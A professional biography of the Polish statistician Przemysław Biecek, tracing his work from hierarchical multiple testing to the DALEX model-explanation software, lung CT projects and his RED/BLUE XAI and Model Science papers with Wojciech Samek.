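# Przemysław Biecek: a professional biography

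## How did Przemysław Biecek come from mathematical statistics to machine learning?

Przemysław Biecek is a Polish mathematician and computer scientist who develops methods and software for finding how machine-learning models reach their outputs and where they fail. He is a full professor at the University of Warsaw and the Warsaw University of Technology, and directs the latter's Centre for Credible AI, according to a biography from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, *Focus Period halmstad University 2026*.

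In his University of Warsaw profile, *prof. dr hab. Przemysław Biecek*, Biecek gives explanation methods and the automatic red-teaming of generative models as his two current subjects. A machine-learning model is a program whose developers adjust a set of numbers until its outputs match known examples. If the model is a short formula, anyone with some training can see what each input contributes. Nobody can do that with millions of numbers, so people in the field call such a model a black box. They also use the term for a model whose owner keeps its inner workings hidden. Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods for finding out what a trained model's outputs depend on. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Model-agnostic methods need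 only the inputs and outputs, so they work on any model. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs or conditions under which a model fails, so that someone can fix the failure.

Polish academic ranks are hard to translate into English. The habilitation is a second degree, above the doctorate, that a researcher earns for independent work. "University professor" is a post that a university gives to its own employee, and English-language biographies usually translate it as "associate professor". The President of Poland confers the separate title of professor, which the holder keeps even after changing employers. Biecek was a university professor for more than eight years before he received the title of professor.

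### Wrocław, and the trouble with testing many things at once

Biecek studied computer science and mathematics in parallel at the Wrocław University of Technology. The CV he compiled in April 2022, *Wykaz opublikowanych prac naukowych, osiągnięć dydaktycznych* (Biecek, 2022), lists a master's degree in each from 2003, with specialisations in software engineering and mathematical statistics respectively. He received his doctorate in mathematics in 2007, also in Wrocław.

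Biecek has said that a seminar drew him to research. In *Zbudować więź ze sztuczną inteligencją*, an interview with the Warsaw University of Technology's technology-transfer centre (CZIiTT PW) during the COVID-19 pandemic, he remembered a charismatic professor in Wrocław, whom he did not name, teaching genetics to statisticians. The examples included the hardness of an eggshell and the amount of milk a cow gives. Many genes each have a small influence on such traits, and the statistician has to work out where on the genome those genes are.

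Much of his doctoral research addressed that problem. In the summer of 2004 he worked at Purdue University in the United States with Rebecca Doerge and Małgorzata Bogdan. Neighbouring stretches of the genome tend to be inherited together, so tests on them give strongly correlated results, and most standard corrections then miss real effects. Biecek worked out how to set the penalty in a model-selection criterion to allow for this correlation. With colleagues in Vienna he studied what happens when the trait does not follow the bell curve that the usual methods assume; his part was to write the software for the more robust estimators and run the simulations. He was also interested in population dynamics. His old staff page at the Polish Academy of Sciences, *Przemysław Biecek*, lists the Penna model (a computer simulation of ageing that represents each individual's genome as a string of bits),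 sex determination and the evolution of recombination.

Biecek's supervisor in mathematics was Witold Klonecki. In *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, on his homepage, Biecek traces his line of advisers from Klonecki through Julian Perkal and Hugo Steinhaus to David Hilbert, and also names Stanisław Cebrat as his doctoral adviser in biology. But the title page of his thesis names only Klonecki as adviser, and his CV lists one doctorate.

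Biecek's 2007 thesis, *Testowanie zbioru hipotez z zadaną relacją hierarchii*, is about testing a set of hypotheses that stand in a hierarchy. A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis, typically that something has no effect, if the data would be surprising enough were it true. At the usual significance level of 0.05, a test rejects a true null hypothesis at most once in 20 times on average. In Biecek's example, if 100 drugs that do nothing are each tested at this level, about five will look effective. By 2007 a microarray experiment could measure the activity of 22,000 genes in a few hours. Testing each gene at the same level would produce about 1,100 false positives if no gene mattered.

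So statisticians control an error rate for the whole set of tests. Write V for the number of true null hypotheses that a procedure rejects, which are the false finds, and R for the number of all hypotheses it rejects. The thesis deals with three rates:

- the per-family error rate, E(V), the expected number of false finds;
- the family-wise error rate, Pr(V ≥ 1), the chance of at least one false find;
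- the false discovery rate, E(V/R), the expected share of false finds among all finds, with the ratio set to zero when there are none.

The first is always at least as large as the second, and the second is at least as large as the third. Procedures that control only the false discovery rate therefore tend to make more correct discoveries, which is why geneticists like them.

Biecek's own problem came from a talk by Adam Zagdański on predicting the functions of genes. Biologists catalogue these functions in the Gene Ontology, which runs from general to specific. A protein that takes part in a specific process must also take part in the broader process that contains it, so results that include the specific process but rule out the broader one are inconsistent. Earlier work on hierarchies controlled only the family-wise rate and derived the hierarchy from the mathematical form of the hypotheses,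 whereas the order in the Gene Ontology comes from their meaning. Biecek let the user specify the hierarchy separately and proved that his procedures control each of the three rates.

The simplest case has two hypotheses, one general and one specific, and a false discovery rate to keep at or below α. The top-down procedure first tests the general hypothesis at level α. If the test does not reject it, the procedure accepts both hypotheses and stops. Otherwise, it tests the specific hypothesis at level 2α. This higher threshold still controls the false discovery rate. When both null hypotheses are true, an error can occur only if the first test rejects, which has probability α. When only the specific one is true, rejecting it makes one of two discoveries false, so the false discovery rate is at most half of 2α, which is α.

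For longer chains, the levels come from a recursive formula, and Biecek included R code for computing them in an appendix. He also showed why it isn't enough to run Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's standard procedure for the false discovery rate and then reject every broader hypothesis above each rejected one. In a chain of 100 hypotheses where only the top one is false, a single chance rejection far down the chain causes all the true hypotheses above it to be rejected too, and the false discovery rate is nearly twice the intended level.

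He then tried four procedures on real data, to predict which of 271 biological functions each of 1,099 proteins performs. He reasoned that a protein probably shares the functions of the proteins it interacts with, so he hid each protein's recorded functions, predicted them from its neighbours and compared the results with the records. His downward procedure for the false discovery rate made 3,892 discoveries, 3,823 of which matched the records. An existing family-wise procedure, adapted to the hierarchy, made 2,300, with 2,255 matches. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because controlling the family-wise error rate is a stricter requirement than controlling the false discovery rate. Most of the proofs also assume that the tests are independent, which is often not the case in genetics, and Biecek named correlation between the tests as something to take up next.

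### From Wrocław to Warsaw, with a stop at the OECD

In October 2007 he took two assistant professor posts in Wrocław, one at the Institute of Mathematics of the Polish Academy of Sciences and the other at the University of Wrocław's Faculty of Biotechnology. A year later he moved to the University of Warsaw, where he was an assistant professor at the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Mechanics until September 2019. He headed the faculty's statistics unit from 2011 to 2014, and for two years from July 2013 he also worked at the university's centre for computational modelling.

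Biecek received his habilitation in biocybernetics and biomedical engineering, specialising in medical statistics, from an institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences in 2013. The field fits what he was publishing. His CV lists papers in journals including *Nephrology Dialysis Transplantation*, the *American Journal of Hematology*, the *American Journal of Physical Anthropology* and *Biometrics*, as well as three papers in the *Journal of Statistical Software*.

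From April to December of that year he was at the OECD in Paris on a Thomas J. Alexander Fellowship, which the OECD gives for policy-relevant research on equity in education and skills. He used data from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-old pupils, to study how family and school factors relate to one another and to achievement. He worked there with Francesca Borgonovi and returned for research visits in 2014 and 2015.

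The Warsaw University of Technology made Biecek a university professor in October 2014 and became his main employer. The University of Warsaw gave him the equivalent post in October 2019. An older version of his homepage, from between those dates, lists him as associate professor at the first and assistant professor at the second. President Andrzej Duda conferred the title of professor on him on 2 February 2023, as recorded in the official gazette, Monitor Polski (*Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w sprawie nadania tytułu profesora*, 2023). His doctorate was in mathematics, his habilitation in biomedical engineering, and his professorial title in technical computer science and telecommunications.

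### Work for companies

He stayed at universities while he also worked in industry. In the pandemic interview with CZIiTT PW, he said that he does not divide research into commercial and academic, and that he had worked in both places for years. According to a biography on ELLIIT's site, however, he was principal data scientist at Samsung and led the data visualisation group at Netezza, an American maker of database systems for large-scale analysis, "before academia". This is wrong about Netezza, because his conference papers for the company date from 2010 and 2011, and he had been teaching at the University of Warsaw since 2008.

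Those papers are about a practical limit of R, which ordinarily keeps all its data in working memory. Dendek, Biecek and colleagues (2010), in *Massively parallel analytics for large datasets in R with nza package*, left the data in Netezza's database, spread over many machines, and ran the computation there so that little data had to move. A year later Dendek, Klopotek and Biecek (2011), in *Large Scale, Massively Parallel Logistic Regression in R*, worked on logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. An existing R package could already handle any number of observations, but it handled large numbers of variables poorly. Its second-order fitting algorithm used a table with an entry for every pair of variables, which grows with the square of their number. The three looked to first-order algorithms, which don't need such a table. By then they gave their affiliation as "Netezza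 Corporation, an IBM Company", and in 2012 IBM gave Biecek an Outstanding Technical Achievement Award.

Biecek's job at Samsung is harder to date. AIhub's *Przemysław Biecek*, a short author biography on an AI news site, lists him as both an associate professor at the Warsaw University of Technology and principal data scientist at Samsung's research institute in Poland at the same time. He became an associate professor in October 2014 and received the higher title in February 2023, so he very probably held the Samsung job for at least part of that period. The CV covers only his academic employment, and neither biography gives a year for the Samsung job.

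On his homepage, Biecek also lists Disney, iQor, PositiveSolutions and LekSeek among the firms for which he has done research and development. The LekSeek work was a publicly funded project that ran through the University of Warsaw from 2018 to 2020, and he coordinated one of its tasks. In 2021 he founded the company Solutions42.ai, which trains clients' staff, writes software, builds models and checks clients' existing models.

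### Textbooks, charts and models

During this time he also wrote textbooks in Polish. *Przewodnik po pakiecie R* ("A Guide to the R Package") came out in 2007, the year of his doctorate, and he believes it was the first printed book on R in Polish. A fourth edition followed in 2017, and according to Biecek's website, one of its four parts dealt with visualisation. R stayed at the centre of his work for a long time, and in 2015 and 2016 he visited Ross Ihaka, one of the language's two creators, in Auckland.

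The second book, *Analiza danych z programem R*, published in 2013 and again in 2017, teaches linear models, which express an outcome as a sum of contributions. A fixed effect is a contribution that interests the researcher in itself, such as that of a drug, and a random effect captures variation between, say, the hospitals that happened to take part. Biecek built the book around worked analyses of real data so that practitioners in biology and medicine could apply the theory to their own problems. Each coefficient in a linear model shows what its variable adds to the result. After teaching such models for years, Biecek was likely to notice when a model lacked this kind of explanation.

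The third, from 2016, is a collection of essays on the art of presenting data, with good and bad examples. Its title, *Odkrywać! Ujawniać! Objaśniać!*, means roughly "Discover! Reveal! Explain!" and closely resembles the subtitle of the book on predictive models that he published with the statistician Tomasz Burzykowski five years later, *Explore, Explain, and Examine Predictive Models*. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence. According to the ELLIIT biography, which is mistaken about Samsung, he now draws on his earlier research on visualising and exploring data to visualise and explore models. The methods are similar, since an analyst plots data to see how one quantity changes with another. A predictive model returns an output for any input, so the analyst can also plot how its prediction changes with a single input, without understanding anything inside the model.

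Biecek's teaching and grants shifted towards machine learning at about the same pace. He began at the University of Warsaw in 2008 with courses on introductory statistics and statistics in medicine, then added data visualisation in 2009 and linear and mixed models in 2010. He taught data mining and big data from 2015, and machine learning and explainable machine learning from 2019. A project he led from 2017 to 2020 applied machine learning to genetic signatures, and another, from 2018 to 2021, funded DALEX, his group's open-source software for explaining predictive models.

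For a while, Biecek worked on both cancer genetics and tools for explaining predictive models. His speaker profile for PyData, a conference for data analysts (*Przemyslaw Biecek*), lists DALEX as his main project and includes a talk on visualising and explaining predictive models, but describes his research as "mainly focused on high-throughput genetic profiling in oncology".

Biecek told CZIiTT PW that the safety of algorithms had become a research subject only recently because, until a few years earlier, there had been too little data and hardware to build very complex models. Such models now existed, he said, but nobody yet knew how to validate them. He wanted a person to be able to converse with "this box", hear the arguments for and against, and then decide.

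## What did he build with the MI2 group and Tomasz Burzykowski?

Biecek built most of his tools for examining models with students in a Warsaw research group, for which he has given two founding dates. On his author page at the e-book shop Leanpub, he writes that he set up MI2-DataLab in 2017, but his entry on the group's own page, *The Team*, gives 2016 as the year he formed MI². The group may have begun earlier still. In an undated post on the blog of the company deepsense.ai, introducing Chodor's *Is there a limit to athletes' abilities in athletic running events?*, Biecek wrote that he was just forming the group. The company's *Contact us* page lists that post five places after one he wrote the day after the RECOMB 2015 conference on computational biology, and he was posting about once a week at the time. So he was probably recruiting in 2015, and 2017 may be the year the group got its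 first large grant.

The name refers to two faculties of mathematics and computing, MIM at the University of Warsaw and MiNI at the Warsaw University of Technology. Both abbreviations start with MI, hence MI squared, and members still come from both faculties. At first the group worked on a variety of topics. The project in that blog post was Witold Chodor's bachelor thesis on how fast people could ever run, at distances from 100 metres to the marathon.

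On GitHub, the group keeps its older projects in an archive called MI^2 group pre-2021 and its later ones under MI2DataLab. The change to its present name, MI2.AI, is hard to date exactly, but Warsaw University of Technology was using the new name in *Artificial intelligence in the fight for healthy lungs*, a news item that seems to date from the summer of 2024.

Three grants funded most of the work. In his CV, Biecek dates the DALEX grant to 2018–2021 and HOMER ("Human Oriented Machine Learning"), which paid for a new research team, to 2019–2024. Both came from the National Science Centre, Poland's funder of basic research. Warsaw University of Technology's catalogue of research teams from around 2021, *Zespoły badawcze Politechniki Warszawskiej*, dates them to 2018–2022 and 2020–2025. The National Centre for Research and Development funded the third, X-LUNGS, from 2021 to 2025. The DALEX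 software didn't start with the DALEX grant. In his 2018 paper on it, Biecek thanked the genetic-signatures project and a European exchange programme called RENOIR.

### The people

Hubert Baniecki appears in the group's list of *Papers* more often than anyone except Biecek. He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in data science at the Warsaw University of Technology in 2021 and 2022, then started a doctorate at the University of Warsaw, which Biecek expected him to defend in 2026. While Baniecki was still an undergraduate, he and Biecek made modelStudio, an extension of DALEX that produces an interactive dashboard for a model. He was also first author of *dalex* (2020), which presents a Python version of DALEX. He, Wojciech Kretowicz, Piotr Piątyszek, Jakub Wiśniewski and Biecek wrote this version from scratch instead of translating the R code. His other main subject is how people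 can manipulate explanations, which belongs with the group's later work on testing models.

Several companion packages began with other members:

- Agnieszka Sitko wrote factorMerger, which groups the values of a categorical input (such as city districts) that a model treats alike.
- Mateusz Staniak worked with Biecek on breakDown and live, two packages that split a single prediction into contributions from its inputs.
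- Alicja Gosiewska made auditor, for examining a model's errors, and then worked out when such contributions mislead.
- Wiśniewski's fairmodels checks whether a yes-or-no classifier treats groups of people differently, and includes methods for reducing the difference.
- Mateusz Krzyziński and Mikołaj Spytek extended the methods to survival models, which predict when something will happen. An input can matter a lot in the first months and hardly at all later, so their explanations vary with time.

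Katarzyna Woźnica worked on automating the choice of a model's settings, and Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik on medical images. Both completed doctorates in 2025.

### How DALEX works

Before DALEX, an analyst comparing a neural network with a linear model had to use different software for each. Biecek (2018), in *DALEX*, used only model-agnostic methods, so one interface could serve every model. The user passes the trained model, a prediction function and validation data (cases with known outcomes for checking the model) to the explain() function. It returns a wrapper that lets the rest of the software handle every model in the same way.

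The user then picks an "explainer", a function that describes one aspect of the model and returns a table of numbers. A common plot function draws the table and can overlay several models in one chart. Some explainers are global and others local. Because each explainer is a separate function, members of the group could add new ones without changing the wrapper.

Permutation importance is a global method. Let L be the model's average error, or loss, on the validation data X with known outcomes y. The software shuffles column k, so that each case gets another case's value for that input, and measures the loss again:

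Iₖ = L(y, f(X with column k shuffled)) − L(y, f(X))

If the model relies on the input, its predictions get worse and Iₖ is large. Leo Breiman introduced the idea for random forests, which average many decision trees, and Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici extended it to any model.

Biecek's example compares a linear model of apartment prices with a random forest. Their mean squared error was the same, so that measure alone gave no reason to prefer either. But most of the forest's errors were small, and about a tenth were larger than the linear model's worst. Shuffling the year of construction barely affected the linear model's predictions but made the forest's clearly worse. Another chart showed why. Price did not rise or fall steadily with the year, and the forest had learned a curve that a straight line can't follow. This suggests that a better version of that input could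 improve the linear model.

The ceteris-paribus profile is local, and its Latin name means "other things being equal". Take one case, with input values a₁ to aₚ, and replace the kth value with z while leaving the others alone:

CPₖ(z) = f(a₁, …, aₖ₋₁, z, aₖ₊₁, …, aₚ)

Plotting this against z shows, for example, how the predicted price of one apartment changes with its floor area. The average of these profiles over many apartments is the partial dependence plot, an older global method.

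Break-down attribution is local too, but it divides a prediction into parts. It starts from the average prediction, E[f(X)], and fixes the inputs at the case's own values one at a time. The credit for the kth input is the change in the expected prediction at its step:

Δₖ = E[f(X) | X₁ = a₁, …, Xₖ = aₖ] − E[f(X) | X₁ = a₁, …, Xₖ₋₁ = aₖ₋₁]

The credits and the starting average add up exactly to the prediction, so they are easy to chart. In 2018 Biecek presented the method as a fast approximation of Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory.

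### Why the order matters

In the model f = 10·x₁·x₂, x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both are 1 in a quarter of cases, so the mean prediction is 2.5. The case to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 10, which is 7.5 points above the mean. The explanation divides those 7.5 points between the two variables.

If x₁ is fixed at 1 first, f is 10 whenever x₂ is 1, so the expected prediction rises to 5 and x₁ gets 2.5. Fixing x₂ at 1 then raises the prediction from 5 to 10, so x₂ gets 5. In the reverse order, x₂ gets 2.5 and x₁ gets 5. Someone who saw only the first chart would conclude that x₂ matters twice as much as x₁, although the two have the same role in the formula.

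The Shapley value averages the credits over all possible orders, which gives each input 3.75. This is fair and no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of order, but it can hide differences in how models behave away from the case being explained. The model g = 7.5·x₁ + 7.5·x₂ − 5 also has a mean of 2.5, predicts 10 at (1, 1), and gives each input 3.75. If x₁ drops to 0, however, f falls to 0 and g only to 2.5.

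A single attribution can't show whether the inputs act separately or together. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) demonstrated this in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, using a model trained on data about the passengers of the *Titanic*. For a two-year-old boy in second class, a random forest predicted a 96.4% chance of survival. When they fixed sex first, then class, then age, travelling second class lowered his chances by 6.6 percentage points and his age raised them by 81.2. When they fixed age before class, age added only 26.6 points and second class added 48. The class effect changed sign because the model treated children in second class differently from adults there. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around the case, gave his age a negative effect on his chances.

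Break Down is Biecek's own method, and the criticism applied to it as much as to its rivals. In both orders, however, age and class together add 74.6 points. Their remedy, iBreakDown, uses this by looking for pairs of inputs that belong together. It first works out Δ₁ and Δ₂, the change in the average prediction when each input is fixed alone, and Δ₁₂, the change when both are. The interaction is what remains:

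Δ₁₂ − Δ₁ − Δ₂

For f this is 7.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and for g it is 7.5 − 3.75 − 3.75 = 0, so the calculation distinguishes two models that the Shapley values could not. When an interaction is large, iBreakDown shows the pair as one item. Checking pairs takes much less computation than comparing every order, because ten inputs have 45 pairs and more than 3.6 million orders. Checking only pairs can miss an effect that needs three inputs at once, although the calculation extends to larger groups with more computation.

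Gosiewska and Biecek also proposed showing the uncertainty on the chart. The software computes the break-down credits for random orders and adds bars to show how much they vary. For f the credits switch between 2.5 and 5, while for g they stay the same. A wide bar means an interaction is probably present. It doesn't measure whether the model is right, since the model is the same for every order.

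The other response is to use more than one method. At (1, 1), the ceteris-paribus profile of f shows that switching off either input takes the prediction from 10 to 0. At (0, 0), the profile is flat because changing one input alone does nothing. Baniecki, Dariusz Parzych and Biecek made combining methods a procedure in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), where the result from one explainer suggests which to use next. They tried it on a model predicting the deaths of COVID-19 patients, and in a user study they found that seeing explanations in sequence may make people's decisions more accurate and more confident. The effect on accuracy matters because a good-looking chart could easily raise confidence without improving decisions.

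### The book with Burzykowski

Tomasz Burzykowski worked with Biecek at Hasselt University in Belgium, where Biecek had research stays at the Center for Statistics in 2011 and in 2017, the year before the DALEX paper. Their 320-page book, *Explanatory Model Analysis*, was published in 2021 and is also free online. Biecek's course on explainable machine learning at the University of Warsaw follows the book.

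After an introduction, the book has a part on exploring single predictions, a part on exploring a model over a whole dataset, and a longer worked case. The methods chapters each cover the intuition, the formulas, an example, and strengths and weaknesses, with code in R and Python. This structure is useful for a reader who has just seen how break-down handles a product of two inputs.

The argument extends one from the 2018 paper, where Biecek complained that modelling had come to mean producing the single most accurate model, as in competitions on the website Kaggle, a job that software could easily automate. He blamed a lack of tools for checking models against what people know about the subject. In the book, he and Burzykowski ask that, for any prediction, a user should be able to find out how strong the evidence for it is, which inputs drove it and how it would change if those inputs did,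 none of which can be learned from accuracy alone.

The Informatics Committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences gave the book its Zdzisław Pawlak prize for an outstanding monograph in computer science. Biecek's CV lists the prize under 2021 among his awards and under 2022 in the entry for the book. My best guess is that it was a 2021 prize presented early in 2022, but the CV doesn't confirm this.

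### Downloads, and two medical projects

DALEX had more than two million downloads by November 2026, according to Nauka w Polsce's *FNP* (2026). An older, undated promotional article, Land of IT Masters' *Virus Infection Risk Calculator from Poland*, gives a figure of over 200,000. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one person can install a package many times and automated systems install it too. Still, two million is a lot for software that only examines existing models.

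The group's most public application was a COVID-19 risk calculator, part of the work of MOCOS, an international team that Tyll Krüger of the Wrocław University of Technology set up to model the epidemic. According to Warsaw University of Technology's *Scientists analyze the development of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Biecek's group modelled the risk of severe illness and death among people with a confirmed infection. Visitors to a website entered their age, sex and existing illnesses and got an estimate of their own risk.

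In his pandemic interview with CZIiTT PW, Biecek gave the example of an official who has 100,000 pulse oximeters (devices that measure oxygen in the blood) and must decide which patients should get them. His group met the health ministry and the national institute of hygiene every week, and he said they used the group's results, though never as the sole basis for a decision. He would not claim to have saved a life, as a doctor can, but he was convinced that the work's indirect effect was positive.

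X-LUNGS was a much larger project, with a budget of 5,755,000 złoty. It aimed to build software that marks and measures changes in the lungs on computed tomography (CT) scans, to save radiologists time. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues had already surveyed published models for diagnosing COVID-19 from lung images. They found many mistakes in how researchers collected the data, built the models and explained them, often because the researchers understood radiography poorly. They then drew up a checklist of minimum conditions for a reliable model. The X-LUNGS team included radiologists and lung specialists, as well as people whose job was to make sure the model did not learn false correlations.

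With the Polish Lung Cancer Group, the team gathered about 40,000 lung CT scans from CDs, according to Science in Poland's *Polish researchers develop AI model based on world's largest chest image database*. The scans were of Polish patients from 2010 to 2018, and some came from cancer screening. They total 40 terabytes, and each is a block of roughly 500 by 500 by 300 points. Training took more than 180,000 hours on graphics processors. The team also used language models to turn old written descriptions of scans into structured training data.

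On the project's site, xLungs, the team describes the database as the largest in Poland, not the "world's largest" as in the headline. Biecek's claim was narrower: one of its datasets would be the largest publicly available collection of chest CT scans in the world.

After three years, the work produced CTSegMate, a model that marks lesions and anatomical features, measures them and searches thousands of reference scans for similar cases. It works with standard medical record formats. Biecek compared such measurements to a blood test, cheap enough for screening and useful in diagnosing many diseases. The reports give no error rates, so it is hard to judge how accurate the model is. In the news item from about 2024, Warsaw University of Technology quoted him as saying that the team had tested the first version and was looking for more medical partners to help test and introduce it. In March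 2025, Research in Poland (2025) still used the future tense to describe how the model would help doctors.

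## What have he and Wojciech Samek argued, and how does his group test models?

Biecek wrote his two main papers on the purpose of explanations with Wojciech Samek, a professor at TU Berlin who heads the artificial intelligence department at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller led the team that in 2015 developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output backwards to show how much each pixel or word contributed.

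One well-known image classifier turned out to recognise horses by a copyright watermark that was common in horse photos. Its accuracy gave no hint of this. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argued that the field needs more methods for this kind of work, which finds faults in bad models and extracts knowledge from good ones. They thought incompatible goals were slowing the field down, and they listed five fallacies:

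- Models are either interpretable or black boxes. In fact a linear model or a decision tree becomes hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and calling it transparent makes people assume that it is correct and unbiased.
- There is one best explanation method. Different methods measure different things, such as how much an input contributed or how sensitive the output is to it, so an analyst needs several.
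- Every prediction has a true explanation, which the method should recover. Researchers often compare a heatmap with a doctor's outline of a tumour, but a mismatch can also mean that the model looked at the wrong thing.
- A user study is the ultimate test of a method. If only developers will ever see an explanation, there is no need to test it on end users. Testing a tool for expert radiologists on medical students can give a false picture.
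- Explanations are there to make users trust the model. Many users can't read them or don't want to, and developers have other reasons to use them.

The horse classifier illustrates the problem with "true" explanations. A heatmap that highlights the watermark would score badly when compared with an outline of the horse, even though it correctly shows what the model used.

### Two kinds of explanation

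Biecek and Samek divided XAI into RED and BLUE. They modelled their argument on a 2001 essay by Leo Breiman, who had divided statisticians into a culture that tries to understand data and one that tries to predict well. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. They are also loose acronyms, with RED standing for "Research, Explore, Debug" and BLUE for "responsiBle, Legal, trUst, Ethics".

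| | RED XAI | BLUE XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Studying data, exploring and debugging models | Responsible models, legal and ethical questions, trust |
| Audience | Developers, auditors, researchers | Customers, patients and other lay users |
| Time of use | Mostly during training | Mostly when the model is in use |
| Desired qualities | Faithful to the model and data, actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

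Their example is a hypothetical model that estimates the risk of dying from COVID-19 and helps decide who gets vaccinated first. Patients and doctors need to see enough of its reasoning to trust it. Developers want to know what it has learned about a new disease and how to test and repair it.

Many real applications mix the two, and other authors list more audiences. Biecek and Samek knew this but kept to two because a short list is easier to remember and use. They suggested "Purple XAI" for methods that serve both groups, such as SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values.

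### Is RED XAI neglected?

Their evidence for neglect comes from review papers. They searched Google Scholar for highly cited reviews from the previous year and discussed 11, but did not give their search terms or a citation threshold. By their count, six were mainly about trust, values or non-technical users, three were about how to evaluate explanations, and two were mainly about finding flaws in models.

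This is thin evidence, because a review shows what its authors chose to write about, and researchers can write about trust while building tools that only engineers can use. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats the opposite complaint, that current XAI methods consider developers too much and everyone else too little. Suraj Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a different imbalance. At XAI workshops he helped run, he saw many new methods but far fewer papers on real applications or the methods' limits, and he came to see the same pattern across the whole field.

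Biecek and Samek point out that a company with a good debugging method may keep it secret as a competitive advantage, which would explain why such methods are less visible. If so, the public literature can't show how much of this work goes on, which weakens their case. It doesn't undermine the narrower claim that reviews give debugging much less space than trust, and that too few researchers use explanations to find out what is wrong with a real model.

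Although the field pays much attention to lay users, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that XAI struggles to make decisions understandable to them, and that explanations often fail to reveal the social bias behind a plainly biased decision.

Two objections are more serious because they also apply to explanations for developers. Cynthia Rudin made the older one in 2019, when she urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. When the point came up in peer review, Biecek and Samek replied that her criticism was about BLUE XAI, where an explanation can make a model that doesn't work look justified. They wrote that developers should question every model, especially in high-stakes settings. That answers the worry about false reassurance, but Rudin also argued that an explanation added afterwards only approximates the model and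 can be wrong. An inaccurate explanation can lead a developer to look for the wrong bug.

Haufe and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness*. They argue that current methods don't address well-defined problems, which limits their use for checking models, improving them and making scientific discoveries, all of which are RED purposes. They want researchers to define the problem first, then score methods on data where the right answer is known. Biecek and Samek accept such scoring in highly controlled settings but think it is misleading in real ones. It seems reasonable to hold both positions, because a method that fails when the answer is known deserves little trust when it isn't, but passing doesn't guarantee it will work on a hospital's data.

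### User studies and the right to object

Biecek and Samek complained that reviewers often ask for user studies, which makes advanced techniques for developers hard to publish. If this demand were common and effective, many published papers would contain such studies. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which only 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. The share is probably higher among papers that propose a method, since the keyword search also picked up papers that don't. Rejected papers don't appear in the search at all. Still, the demand for user studies doesn't seem to be a general obstacle to publication.

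Developers also misread explanations. In *Model Science* (2025), their next joint paper, Biecek and Samek cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misinterpreted the output of interpretability tools and became overconfident in the model. So a RED method also needs testing with the right people. The best measure is whether they find more faults, rather than whether they like the explanation. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) similarly uses scored performance as its main outcome and reports people's impressions separately. One reason is that explanations can make people rely more on advice whether it is right or wrong. Measuring performance is close to Biecek and Samek's own criterion, that a method is good if it brings its audience a measurable benefit.

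Their argument is less complete on contesting decisions. They say that a BLUE explanation should help a person accept or challenge a decision, but they also call it "wiser" to design explanations for developers than to rely on those served to end users. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) partly supports that preference. It describes a division of labour in which experts validate, audit and monitor a model, and the people it affects are entitled to assurance that the experts have done so properly. On that view, RED work produces something the public needs.

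Evidence that a model works well overall doesn't help a loan applicant whose income the bank recorded wrongly. The applicant may be the only person who could spot the mistake, provided someone tells them that income decided the case. For decisions like this, better tools for developers can't replace an explanation to the person affected.

The two kinds are also hard to keep fully apart. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns that explanations designed only to be faithful to the model can be useless to people, while those designed only for people may have little to do with what the model did. Biecek and Samek call the overlap "purple XAI" but don't explain how one explanation could meet both standards.

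### Later uses of the distinction

Other researchers have used RED and BLUE mainly to decide who should get which explanation. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) built them into LoBOX, a governance framework for systems that nobody can make fully transparent. An organisation first removes avoidable obscurity, such as missing documentation, then sets limits on what remains, and finally relies on outside oversight to earn trust. Developers and auditors get RED explanations and lay people get BLUE ones. Herrera and Calderón care most about whether the people affected can challenge the outcome, so they give contesting a larger role than Biecek and Samek did.

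The labels are easy to mix up, though. Herrera and Calderón give the example of a welfare agency that starts giving applicants specific reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. They call these changes RED, although the audience and purpose are plainly BLUE by the original definition.

In *Explainability in Context* (2025), Bello, Bello and colleagues kept the colours but considered two audiences too few. They separate developers, owners, regulators, domain experts, and end users together with society, and show the non-technical audiences in two shades of blue. Their framework has one level for fidelity to the model, one for combining human and machine expertise, and one for making the result understandable to non-experts. Francisco Herrera co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence of influence.

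### Model Science

In August 2025, Biecek and Samek widened the argument from explanations to everything that can be done with a trained model. They described data science as fitting many models to a fixed dataset and usually keeping the best, and proposed Model Science, in which analysts study a fixed model using varied data. These might include its training data, next year's data, data from another country or artificial examples made to provoke a mistake. They thought this change necessary because a single large model can now serve millions of people in tasks that its makers never planned for.

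They divide the discipline into four pillars. Verification means testing whether the model works, and explanation means finding out how. Control means changing the model's behaviour, preferably without complete retraining, for example by editing a fact stored in a language model. Interface covers the tools through which people explore a model and learn when to trust it. The pillars are meant to work together, so that a test reveals a fault, an explanation locates its cause, and a control method repairs it.

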